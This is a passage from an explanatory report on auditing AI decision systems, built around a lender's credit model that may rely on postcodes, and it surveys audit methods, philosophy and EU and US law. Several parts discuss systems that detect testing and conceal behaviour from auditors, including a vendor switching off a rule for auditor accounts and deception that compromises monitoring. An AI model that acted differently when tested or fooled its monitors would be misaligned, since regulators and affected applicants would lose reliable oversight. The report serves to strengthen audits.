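Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial that combines three kinds of internal evidence, so that no single method decides the result. A developer would supply a probe, an experiment that disables the components thought to produce a behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent auditor would reproduce each result on secure hardware and publish the outcome, including failures. They say they would substantially revise their view if such trials worked no better than well-designed behavioural tests. AuditBench gives some reason to expect that outcome,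 but it tested different tools.

Their table also makes query tests for bias, in the first row, look more reliable than they are. These tests are sufficient only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. If the vendor's software detected an auditor's account and switched off the postcode rule, thousands of matched pairs would show equal treatment. The difficulty of checking a claim depends less on its type than on whether the system can detect testing.

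### Positive controls

When an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the audit may not work. A positive control helps distinguish these possibilities. The auditor plants a known fault and checks whether the same procedure finds it, much as a laboratory runs a test on a sample known to be infected.

In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) nearly published three false results while checking that language models don't use later words when processing earlier ones. Using later words would make a model look better in tests than it is in use. To check for this, they run a model twice on texts that differ only in the last token, then compare its internal values for all the earlier tokens. Any difference shows that the model used the last token when processing earlier ones.

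Three models in the Falcon-H1 family showed no difference at all, an apparently perfect result, because they hadn't loaded properly and gave the same output whatever the input. When Kim and colleagues planted 24 leaks in each model, the test found none of them. They now accept a clean result only if the test has found planted faults in the same loaded copy of the model.

On eight other models, the test found all 192 planted leaks and identified the layer where each one began. In a comparison on four models, a version that used only the final output also detected every leak but couldn't locate any of them. Access to the internals didn't improve detection in that comparison, but it showed where the leaks began, which an engineer needs to know to repair the fault.

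A control can pass and still give false confidence. Kim and colleagues first used texts of 48 tokens, but some models process text in blocks of 128 or 256 tokens. Repeating the test at 48 tokens could not have revealed a kind of leak that occurs only between blocks. With longer texts, they found this leak in two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H.

An auditor with only query access can run a positive control on the lender's model. Liu and Yang planted their flaws in the tool that returned each model's predictions, so they didn't need to alter the model. The lender's regulator could similarly place a small program between the model and the auditors that changes approvals to refusals for a few postcodes in some rounds and leaves the answers alone in others. The auditors wouldn't know which rounds were which, and the untouched rounds would show how often they reported a planted flaw when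 there was none.

A clean report is much stronger evidence when the detection rate is high. Suppose 1 model in 5 has a particular kind of fault, and the auditors never raise false alarms. If they find 96% of such faults, a clean report lowers the chance that the model has one from 20% to about 1%. If they find 22%, roughly the average on AuditBench's hardest models, the chance is still about 16%.

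The rule of three applies to controls as well. Liu and Yang's script found all 24 planted flaws, but a script that misses nearly 12% of such flaws would still have a 5% chance of finding all 24. The planted faults also need to resemble the real ones. A script that detects large, crude postcode rules may still miss a slight penalty spread over several fields. To plant hidden objectives, the regulator would have to train them into copies of the model, which requires the weights, and nobody knows how closely they would resemble objectives that arose by accident.

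### Building models that people can read

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, would avoid part of this problem by building models that produce several intermediate results, in terms people understand, on the way to each output. The rest of the calculation would have to depend on each result, so that changing one would change what follows.

Yang's example is a customer-service model that calculates a refund at a checkpoint, where someone can inspect and correct the amount before the money goes out. A lender's model might have checkpoints for income, debt payments and the debt-to-income ratio. An auditor could change the ratio from 43% to 38% at its checkpoint and see whether the refusal became an approval. This would be better evidence of why the model refused the loan than a written chain of thought.

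The calculations between checkpoints would remain opaque, so a postcode could still influence the income figure or the final decision unless the design kept it out. Yang's paper is an argument without experiments. Yang acknowledges that existing models of this type mostly handle narrow tasks, and that nobody has yet built a set of symbols broad enough for a general-purpose language model. Lending is a narrow task, so a lender might not have to wait for such a set. But the lender would have to replace its model, because no governance layer can add these checkpoints from outside.

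## When reliable outputs are enough and when reasons are owed

Some philosophers would say that a lender whose model has predicted defaults well for years needn't replace it with one people can read, because a good record can justify relying on a process nobody understands. Their critics think an applicant who is refused a loan is owed more than the assurance that the model is usually right. Credit law is similarly divided, since some rules mainly concern whether a model works and others what the applicant is told.

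### Relying on a good record

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) argues that people can justifiably believe the result of a computer simulation, such as a model of how an epidemic spreads, without checking every step. A long simulation has more steps than any person could check in a lifetime, so if checking them all were required, nobody could justifiably believe the results of most computational science.

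They replace it with computational reliabilism, which adapts a theory of knowledge by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. On this view, a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. An expert birdwatcher can know which species has landed on a branch even if she can't describe how she recognised it. A novice who guesses the species correctly doesn't know it, because guessing is unreliable.

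Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require reasons for thinking so, and they list four sources:

- Verification checks that the software correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis checks whether differently built models give the same result.
- A history of successes and failures shows how similar methods have performed.
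- Expert knowledge also counts, although by itself it is usually weak evidence.

Each source must also be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of justification ends. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. A lender could collect most of this evidence without reading its model's weights.

Medicine provides some of the best examples for this position. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely, but clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. If careful testing is a better guide than explanation, choosing a less accurate medical model because people can understand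 how it works may lead to avoidable deaths.

### Where a good record falls short

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that one terrible error can be a good reason to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that people should trace such an error to the evidence that made the algorithm seem reliable. That evidence may not apply in the new conditions, may be of the wrong kind, or may leave something out.

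One of Durán's examples is NarxCare, software that wrongly flagged a patient as a drug user because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody assessing the software had considered that possibility. Durán also proposes rerunning an algorithm under similar conditions after a serious error. If the error recurs, it is probably systematic. If it doesn't, it may have been bad luck, and people can still regard the algorithm as reliable.

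This reply works only once somebody has noticed the error, and Durán assumes that the relevant experts will recognise serious errors. The refused loan doesn't look like an error, because the rule permits a refusal at 43%. Model B from the earlier examples, which refuses people above 40% only in certain postcodes, would refuse this applicant on every rerun.

The lender would also have trouble measuring how accurate its refusals are, because it finds out whether the people it approves repay, but not whether the people it refuses would have repaid. To estimate that, it could lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse, or find out whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders.

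Even perfect information about repayment wouldn't settle the applicant's complaint. Suppose the model is right in 95% of 10,000 decisions, which leaves 500 errors. Its accuracy is the same whether those errors are spread evenly or 120 of them are postcode-based refusals of people who would have repaid. And if the applicant would have defaulted, the refusal was accurate, but her postcode still wouldn't be a permitted reason for it.

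Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, want to repair computational reliabilism. They argue that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together. When a rescue robot's screen reads "door, 100%", a beginner may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The beginner's beliefs are less reliable than the developer's, even though the software is the same. A loan officer's beliefs are less reliable in the same way if the officer treats every "refuse" as settled.

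Schmidt and Blatt also think that the required success rate should rise with the moral stakes, and that the rates for different social groups matter. Since most people can't judge for themselves whether a system meets these standards, they would rely on independent certifiers. The certifiers would need a list of the system's main parts, design choices and expected problems, so some transparency is still necessary. Certification might well expose the postcode pattern if someone thought to break down the error rates by area.

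Smart, James and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*. They accept that a model's reliability can justify believing its output, and they think many calls for explainability are misplaced. But they argue that reliability can't morally justify a decision with severe consequences for someone, such as keeping a prisoner in jail or refusing a loan. The person must be able to contest the decision, and someone must be accountable for it. Nobody can argue with an opaque model or tell it about extenuating circumstances, so Smart and colleagues propose surrounding it with human procedures called a "moral wrapper".

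A right to contest a decision is worth much less to someone who doesn't know what to contest. A defender of reliability could accept the wrapper and still say that nobody needs to understand the model, because an officer could hear the applicant's case and overrule the refusal. A hearing would help if the lender had counted a loan she has already repaid, since the letter cites the ratio and she can dispute it, but it would do little about her postcode, which the letter doesn't mention.

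### Using a model people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for using models that are interpretable from the start rather than explaining opaque ones after the fact. An explanation such as LIME's simple formula is a second model. If it matched the first model everywhere, the lender could use it instead. If it doesn't, it will be wrong for some applicants, who won't know that their explanations are wrong.

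Her position also depends on the claim that an interpretable model can often perform as well as an opaque one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, calling it unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It adds that most people who use machine learning don't try to build an interpretable model. If the two kinds of model are equally accurate, choosing the interpretable one doesn't reduce accuracy, so the argument that it would lead to more deaths no longer holds.

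Choosing a model that people can read sometimes means giving up accuracy. In a well-known example, a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their risk. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

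Both sides can use this example. Rudin's side can point to a dangerous pattern that a good accuracy score did not reveal. A defender of reliability can answer that the network accurately predicted deaths under existing care, and that nobody had tested it for deciding who should receive that care. That answer is fair, but test designers would have to foresee the problem without being able to see the pattern, which is difficult.

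In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that preferring interpretable medical AI is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that patients benefit only if doctors interpret and use a system's output well. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore or misread. A clinical trial could test whether it does, so evidence should be able to settle this part of the disagreement.

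The case for a readable model is stronger in lending than in much of medicine, because a loan form has a limited number of named fields, which suit simple models better than scans or free text do. Anyone who read the lender's rule could see whether it had one limit for everybody, a list of postcodes, or two limits that happen to be equal. But they would still have to judge whether the rule is fair, and a vendor could keep even a simple rule secret.

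### Telling the applicant what would have changed the answer

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, take a position between these two. They start from the needs of the person affected, who may want to understand the decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. A statement such as "if your debt ratio had been 40%, we would have approved the loan" can help with these aims without anyone having to understand the model or the vendor having to reveal its weights.

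To produce such a statement, software looks for the closest application that would have succeeded:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approve

Here x is the original application, x′ is an altered one, f is the model, and d measures how far apart the two applications are. Someone has to choose d, and in the loan case that choice affects which approved application is closest. Suppose each percentage point of the debt ratio adds 1 to the distance. If a change of postcode adds 5, the closest approval under model B is the same application at 40%, a distance of 3. If a change of postcode adds 2, the closest approval is at 43% in another postcode.

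The most serious objection is that both statements are true and the lender decides which one to send. It would naturally prefer the one about debt. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help, but the lender would still choose them. They also recognise that leaving a protected characteristic unchanged in a counterfactual isn't evidence that the characteristic was irrelevant.

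Different purposes can also favor different explanations. The statement about debt is more useful to an applicant who wants a loan next year, since she can pay off debt more easily than she can move house, but the one about her postcode is more useful if she wants to challenge the decision. A lender could send only the statement about debt and honestly call it helpful advice, while leaving out the one more useful for a challenge.

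### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the rating company had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the assessment. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the EU's Court of Justice, the CJEU, what the company had to do in practice.

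The judgment of 27 February 2025 requires an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that handing over a complex formula or an algorithm would therefore not comply. The Court also suggested that telling the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed.

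A company can't refuse to give an explanation just by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. This rule matters for a lender that rents its model, but it helps only when secrecy is what prevents an explanation.

The word "actually" brings this duty close to a reasons claim. If the model had used the applicant's postcode, a general description of credit scoring would not be enough. A log can show which data went into the model, and a gate can check that the explanation mentions them and avoids jargon, but neither shows how the model used the data. Tests that change one feature at a time would give the lender some evidence of that.

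The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Four of its articles matter most here:

- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, so a lender and its vendor have considerable freedom over what else to log. The minimum time for keeping logs is generally six months.
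- Article 13 requires the vendor to make the system clear enough for the lender to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and known limitations.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, resist relying on it too readily, and override its output.
- Article 86 gives a person significantly affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

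These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other three, but it covers only high-risk systems, so an applicant probably could not rely on it before December 2027. Until then, the GDPR right, which the Omnibus did not postpone, is more useful.

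### What American law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Its implementing rule, Regulation B, requires a "specific" statement of the "principal reason(s)", as quoted in The WBK Firm's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*. Bankers Compliance's *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular* explains that a lender can't meet this requirement by citing internal policies or saying that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.

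*Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, states that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify those reasons accurately.

The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's page *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lenders no longer have the regulator's explicit answer about complex algorithms, but withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal a statute or a regulation. The duty to give specific reasons still applies, and neither the Act nor the regulation exempts opaque models.

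A gate can check that the refused applicant's letter gives a specific reason and a correct figure, but not whether that reason was a principal one. Under model B, the postcode also contributed to the refusal, so a letter that lists only the ratio is hard to defend.

Bank supervisors focus more on whether the model works. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

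The guidance recommends evidence similar to Durán and Formanek's. Banks should compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, monitor its performance as conditions change, and have objective experts challenge it. Where examining the theory behind a model is impractical, they can use interpretability measures or compare it with other models. A bank that rents a model should still validate it, even if the vendor withholds the code and data. These checks all concern behaviour claims. The guidance also defines model risk by its potential financial consequences, so a bank could easily overlook an unfair refusal that costs it little.

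The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It also excludes simple rule-based software. If a lender used a conventional scoring model to decide, a language model to write the letter and a rule-based gate to check it, the guidance would cover only the scoring model. It would not cover a language model that read the bank statements and made the decision itself. Banks are still expected to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative ones.

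The guidance isn't binding. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices.

### Meeting a duty and verifying a claim

A lender can often provide the document or control that a law requires without anyone checking whether the claim behind it is true. The table compares the required document or control with a check of the claim itself for the refused loan.

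| Duty | Main kind of claim | What a gate and a log could do | What would still need checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: logging | Record | The log could satisfy most of it | Whether the log is complete and its entries are true |
| AI Act, Article 13: information for the lender | Behaviour | Little, since the vendor has to supply documents and test results | Whether the stated accuracy holds for this lender's applicants |
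| AI Act, Article 14: human oversight | Behaviour of the whole system, and a record of each review | Hold the letter until an officer acts, and log the action | Whether the officer understood the case and felt free to disagree |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation | Record of the system's role, and reasons | Supply the record, and check that an explanation exists | Whether the stated elements led to the decision |
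| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Reasons | List the data used, and check the wording | Whether the explanation describes what the model actually did |
| Regulation B: reasons for refusal | Reasons | Check that the reason is specific and the figure is correct | Whether it was a principal reason |
| US model risk guidance (not binding) | Behaviour | Supply past decisions for testing | Whether the model works, including for people it refused |

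None of these rules requires cryptographic proof of which model ran. Provenance matters indirectly, because a bank that validated version 7 has learned little about a decision made by version 8. The gate is best at checking conformity, in this case that the lender's own policy permits a refusal at 43%, but none of these duties is mainly about whether a decision followed the lender's policy.

The three duties to explain a decision are the hardest to meet with a gate and a log, because a letter can have every required element and still give the wrong reason. The lender could reduce that risk by testing the stated reason on its model before sending the letter, and it could keep the results with the file. For this applicant, the test would show the effect of her postcode, and the lender would then have to decide whether it could defend the refusal.

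## How to weigh a claim that a system is auditable

A lender that has met its legal duties can produce logs, gate reports, test results and letters, and may call its whole system auditable because of them. A buyer, regulator or auditor then has to decide what that description is worth. They can do this in six steps:

1. Name the exact claim.
2. Find the evidence for it.
3. Ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false.
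4. Ask who can check the evidence, with what access, and how independent they are of the operator.
5. Work out what share of cases the evidence covers.
6. State what remains unverified.

People skip the third step most easily, because evidence can be genuine, complete and independently checked and still have no bearing on the claim.

### Turning a slogan into a claim

"Our credit decisions are auditable" is too vague to check. A checkable claim names a system, a period, a property and a threshold, such as "A different postcode would have changed fewer than 5% of the decisions that model version 7 made between January and June 2026." This is also clearly a claim about the model's behaviour, so a log would not be proof of it.

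The threshold needs a justification too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists open problems in its own argument that an AI system is safe, including that nobody derived the overall target of 1 in 10,000 or assessed how much confidence it deserves. The lender's 5% would be just as arbitrary unless somebody explained why 4% was acceptable.

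For the second step, *Can Your AI Survive An Audit?* (2026), a guide by the law firm ENSafrica, has some useful questions. If a policy requires human review of high-risk outputs, who does the review, do they record it, and can they reject the output? Can the organisation tell when a vendor has changed the underlying model? The firm also recommends keeping a register of every AI system in use, since employees may use tools nobody approved. For example, if a loan officer pastes applications into a public chatbot, that use won't appear in the lender's log.

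Much of the evidence may belong to the vendor. ENSafrica warns that traditional audit clauses generally don't cover AI systems, so a buyer should negotiate access to test results and notice of model changes before signing.

### Connecting the evidence to the claim

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation make this connection in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A common notation for safety cases consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Engineers break a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, and they use the arguments to explain why the evidence is relevant.

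The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case for placing evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two. For the postcode claim, the evidence might be that the model gave the same answer to both applications in each of 60 pairs that differed only in postcode. The argument would have to show that the test applications resemble real ones and that the lender uses the model the auditor tested. If either is false, the 60 results could be accurate without supporting the claim.

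Safety engineers call a reason for doubting such an argument a defeater. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe three types, which in the loan case might look like this:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself. For example, the complaints file shows that the model often gave different answers to applicants with the same finances and different postcodes.
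- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence. Perhaps the lender ran the tests itself and handed over only a summary.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. If every test applicant had a debt ratio below 35%, the model might have approved them all wherever they lived.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building these arguments, requires a thorough search for defeaters and a record of how people dealt with each one. A buyer could ask to see that record. An unresolved defeater doesn't necessarily invalidate the case, as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out, but it shows where the argument needs work. One unresolved defeater in that paper's own argument is that two claims rest on the same evaluation method, so a flaw in it could weaken both.

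Confidence also falls as an argument depends on more claims. Barrett and colleagues studied a safety-case fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. By the same arithmetic, a lender that was 95% sure of each of the five claims about the refused loan could be only 77% sure of all five. Both calculations treat the doubts as independent. Several different arguments for the same claim might raise confidence in it.

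A safety case can also turn into what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They object to arguments that a system is safe because its developer tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe mainly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. A lender could strengthen its case with evidence of design decisions, such as keeping postcodes out of the training data.

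### Would the evidence look different if the claim were false?

Bayes' rule puts a number on this question. If C is the claim and E is the evidence, the probability of the claim after seeing the evidence is

P(C | E) = P(E | C) P(C) / [P(E | C) P(C) + P(E | not C) P(not C)]

Here P(C) is the probability of the claim before seeing the evidence. P(E | C) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. When those two chances are equal, they cancel out and the probability of the claim doesn't change.

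Suppose that 20% of the lender's draft letters contain a wrong figure, and that the gate stops 90% of those letters and 5% of the correct ones. For 1,000 letters:

| Figure in the letter | Letters | Stopped | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Correct | 800 | 40 | 760 |

The gate passes 780 letters, and 20 of them (2.6%) are wrong, so a pass is good evidence that the figure is right. The lender could estimate the 20% by checking a random sample of drafts by hand, and the other two rates by running the gate on letters whose figures are already known to be right or wrong. This result depends on real errors resembling those in the test. If the gate stopped only half of the real errors, 100 of the 860 letters it passed would be wrong, or about 12%.

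Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the model relies on the applicant's postcode. This figure is a judgement, which an auditor might base on how often similar models have turned out to do so. The gate compares a figure with a file and a rule, so we assume that it passes 78% of letters whether or not the model uses postcodes. After a pass, the chance of reliance is

(0.2 × 0.78) / (0.2 × 0.78 + 0.8 × 0.78) = 0.2

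It is still 20%, and under this assumption it would stay there after a million passes. If a model that relied on postcodes also refused some people below the 40% limit, the gate would stop those letters. The auditor could then learn a little from the pass rate about whether the model relied on postcodes.

Paired tests are much more informative. Assume that reliance would flip at least 5% of decisions when only the postcode changes, and that a model which ignores postcodes never flips. The chance that a model relying on postcodes gets through 60 independent pairs without a flip is then at most 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. After 60 pairs with no flip, the chance of reliance is at most

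(0.2 × 0.046) / (0.2 × 0.046 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.011

or about 1%. That figure depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row after the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Chance of reliance after 60 pairs with no flip |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.1% |
| The chance before testing was 50% | 4.4% |
| Reliance flips only 1% of decisions | 12% |
| The pairs are near-copies of 6 applications, so they count as 6 tests | 16% |
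| There is a 1 in 10 chance that a system relying on postcodes hides this from auditors | 3.4% |

More tests, or more varied ones, would fix most of these problems, but not concealment. With a 1 in 10 chance of concealment, even unlimited tests with no flip couldn't lower the chance of reliance below 2.4%, because a system that hides the pattern passes them all. To address concealment, the auditor would have to test the system without its operator knowing.

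Barrett and colleagues recommend looking at how much the evidence changes the probability, since a high final probability may only reflect a high starting one. In the example, a pass from the gate raises the chance that a letter's figure is correct from 80% to 97.4%. If 99% of drafts were already correct, the lender could advertise that 99% of its letters were correct even if the gate passed every draft.

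They also give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence adds. It adds most when the first piece didn't already make it likely. A second gate with the same error rates but independent mistakes would cut the lender's 2.6% to about 0.3%, while a copy of the first gate would leave it unchanged.

### Who checked, and what they could see

Financial auditors have long-established rules about which evidence to prefer. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees company auditors in the United States, generally ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company. It also ranks evidence that auditors obtain directly above evidence they obtain indirectly, and original documents above copies. More evidence of the same type can't compensate for poor quality, so 10,000 of the lender's own gate reports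 might be weaker evidence than 60 tests that a regulator runs.

Asking employees isn't enough on its own to show that a control works. If a loan officer tells an auditor that she reads every file before approving a refusal, the auditor should look for support, such as a record of when she opened the files. Watching her work has limits too. The PCAOB notes that people may carry out a process differently when they are being observed.

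Under the standard, an auditor also considers whether a test is meant to find overstatement or understatement, a distinction that is useful for logs. To find false entries, an auditor can pick entries from the log and look for the original applications. To find missing entries, the auditor has to start outside the log, for example with the vendor's bills, and look for matching entries in the log.

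An independent auditor still needs enough access. Brundage and colleagues combine independence and access in four assurance levels for audits of companies that build the most advanced AI models. Each level includes the access of the levels below it. The proposal came from a group led by AVERI in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the organization as a US non-profit think tank that wants to make such audits effective and universal.

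| Level | Access for the auditor | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of the system, with safety filters on or off; the model's reasoning text; some internal information | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; safety cases; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
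| 3, high | Full access to all models and the training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several separately chosen audit teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

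Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in early and late 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

At level 2, auditors verify that the company deploys the system they examined, whereas at level 1 they take most of the company's statements at face value. This difference also matters in a much smaller audit, such as one of a single lender's credit model. If a level 1 audit of version 7 finds sixty clean pairs, the auditors still have only the lender's word that it uses version 7.

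How much evidence an auditor gets may also depend on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test that begins with a presumption. If the regulator presumes that the lender complies, the lender has little reason to hand over data, since an auditor who ran no tests would also find no violation. If the regulator presumes that postcodes flip at least 5% of decisions, the lender has to supply enough evidence to overturn that presumption. Sixty pairs with no flipped decisions would narrowly meet the usual 5% significance level, because the chance of that result is at most 4.6% if the presumption is true.

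New York City requires "statistically significant" bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Cen and Alur point out that the law doesn't specify which presumption the audit should test. They add that a statistical test can reject a presumption but can't confirm it. A finding of no significant bias may therefore mean only that the sample was small.

### What share of cases the evidence covers

A gate can check every letter, so full coverage is realistic for a conformity claim. For other claims, auditors usually test a sample. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who selects items for a particular characteristic can't project the results to the rest. If the auditor examines the lender's 50 largest loans, the findings apply only to those 50. A random sample of 50 would provide less evidence about large loans but some evidence about all the lender's loans.

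An accurate audit of one part of a system can also mislead people about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The lender might submit its well-behaved mortgage model for audit while an unaudited model handles personal loans. Or it might leave the model alone but change the system instructions or loosen a filter a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions change. For the lender, the report would name the model version, the system instructions and the gate's rules, and a change to any of them would trigger a new check.

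### What remains unverified

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past accounts, distinguishes two levels of confidence that accountants can express, called reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, they reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and give an opinion, such as "in our opinion, the lender's refusals complied with its 40% rule". For limited assurance, they do less work, accept more risk, and report only whether anything came to their attention that makes them believe the information is materially wrong.

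Readers can easily read too much into a limited conclusion. An auditor who had read 1,000 gate reports could truthfully write that nothing in them suggested reliance on postcodes, but that statement would be worthless because the reports would have looked the same if the model did rely on postcodes. The IAASB standard partly guards against this by requiring limited assurance to be meaningful, which means raising users' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. If practitioners can't obtain the assurance they need and a qualified conclusion wouldn't be enough, they must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw. An auditor who has only gate reports should do the same when asked whether the letters give the model's real reasons.

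According to Diakopoulos, strong auditors state their questions, their thresholds and how their data or sampling might limit the findings. This makes it harder for the audited company to dismiss the results by attacking the method. But he stresses that an audit only produces information, and that someone else has to act on it.

### Matching evidence to claims

The table shows what an auditor can conclude from common kinds of evidence. "Settles" means the evidence can show whether the claim is true if the stated conditions hold, "supports" means it can make the claim more or less likely, and a dash means it is irrelevant to the claim.

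| Evidence | Record | Provenance | Conformity | Behaviour | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule check on an output | – | – | Settles | – | – |
| Verdict from a second model | – | – | Supports | – | – |
| Log with fingerprints held outside the company | Supports | Supports | Supports | Supports | – |
| Hardware attestation or proof of execution | Supports | Settles | – | – | – |
| Replay of a recorded decision | Supports | Supports | – | – | – |
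| The model's stated reasons | – | – | – | – | Supports |
| Test queries, including paired tests | – | – | – | Supports | Supports |
| Access to the model's internals | – | – | – | Supports | Supports |

A rule check can settle whether an output conforms to a rule only if the rule is exact, the code implements it correctly and the data are accurate. Execution evidence can settle which system produced the output only if it covers the filters and settings as well as the model's weights, and the auditor trusts the hardware or cryptography behind it.

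Nothing in the table settles a record claim, since even an unaltered log can be incomplete or wrong. But a log does help an auditor assess the conformity and behaviour claims, because it preserves past decisions to check and compare.

Test queries can usually either prove or disprove a claim about how a model behaves, but not both. For example, one pair of queries that consistently gets different answers refutes a claim of equal treatment, but matching answers don't prove the claim unless the tests cover every possible input. For a claim about why a model gives the answers it does, paired tests combined with experiments on the model's internals would be stronger evidence than either alone, and the model's own account would be the weakest.

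### Three overstatements, rewritten

"Every decision is fully explainable because every output is logged" treats a record as an explanation. If the lender has a protected log and has compared it with the vendor's bills, it could say:

> The log contains the application, the recorded model version, the answer and the letter for each decision since 1 March. The number of entries matches the vendor's bills, and fingerprints held by the regulator would reveal later changes. The log does not show why the model gave an answer.

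The lender would have to test the reasons for the model's refusals before it could say anything about them. It might add that it reran 40 disputed refusals with a lower debt ratio and that the model approved 38. That would show that the ratio mattered in those 38 cases, though other factors could have mattered too.

"Our verification layer guarantees that every refusal letter is accurate" turns a useful error rate into a guarantee. With the figures from the earlier example, the lender could say:

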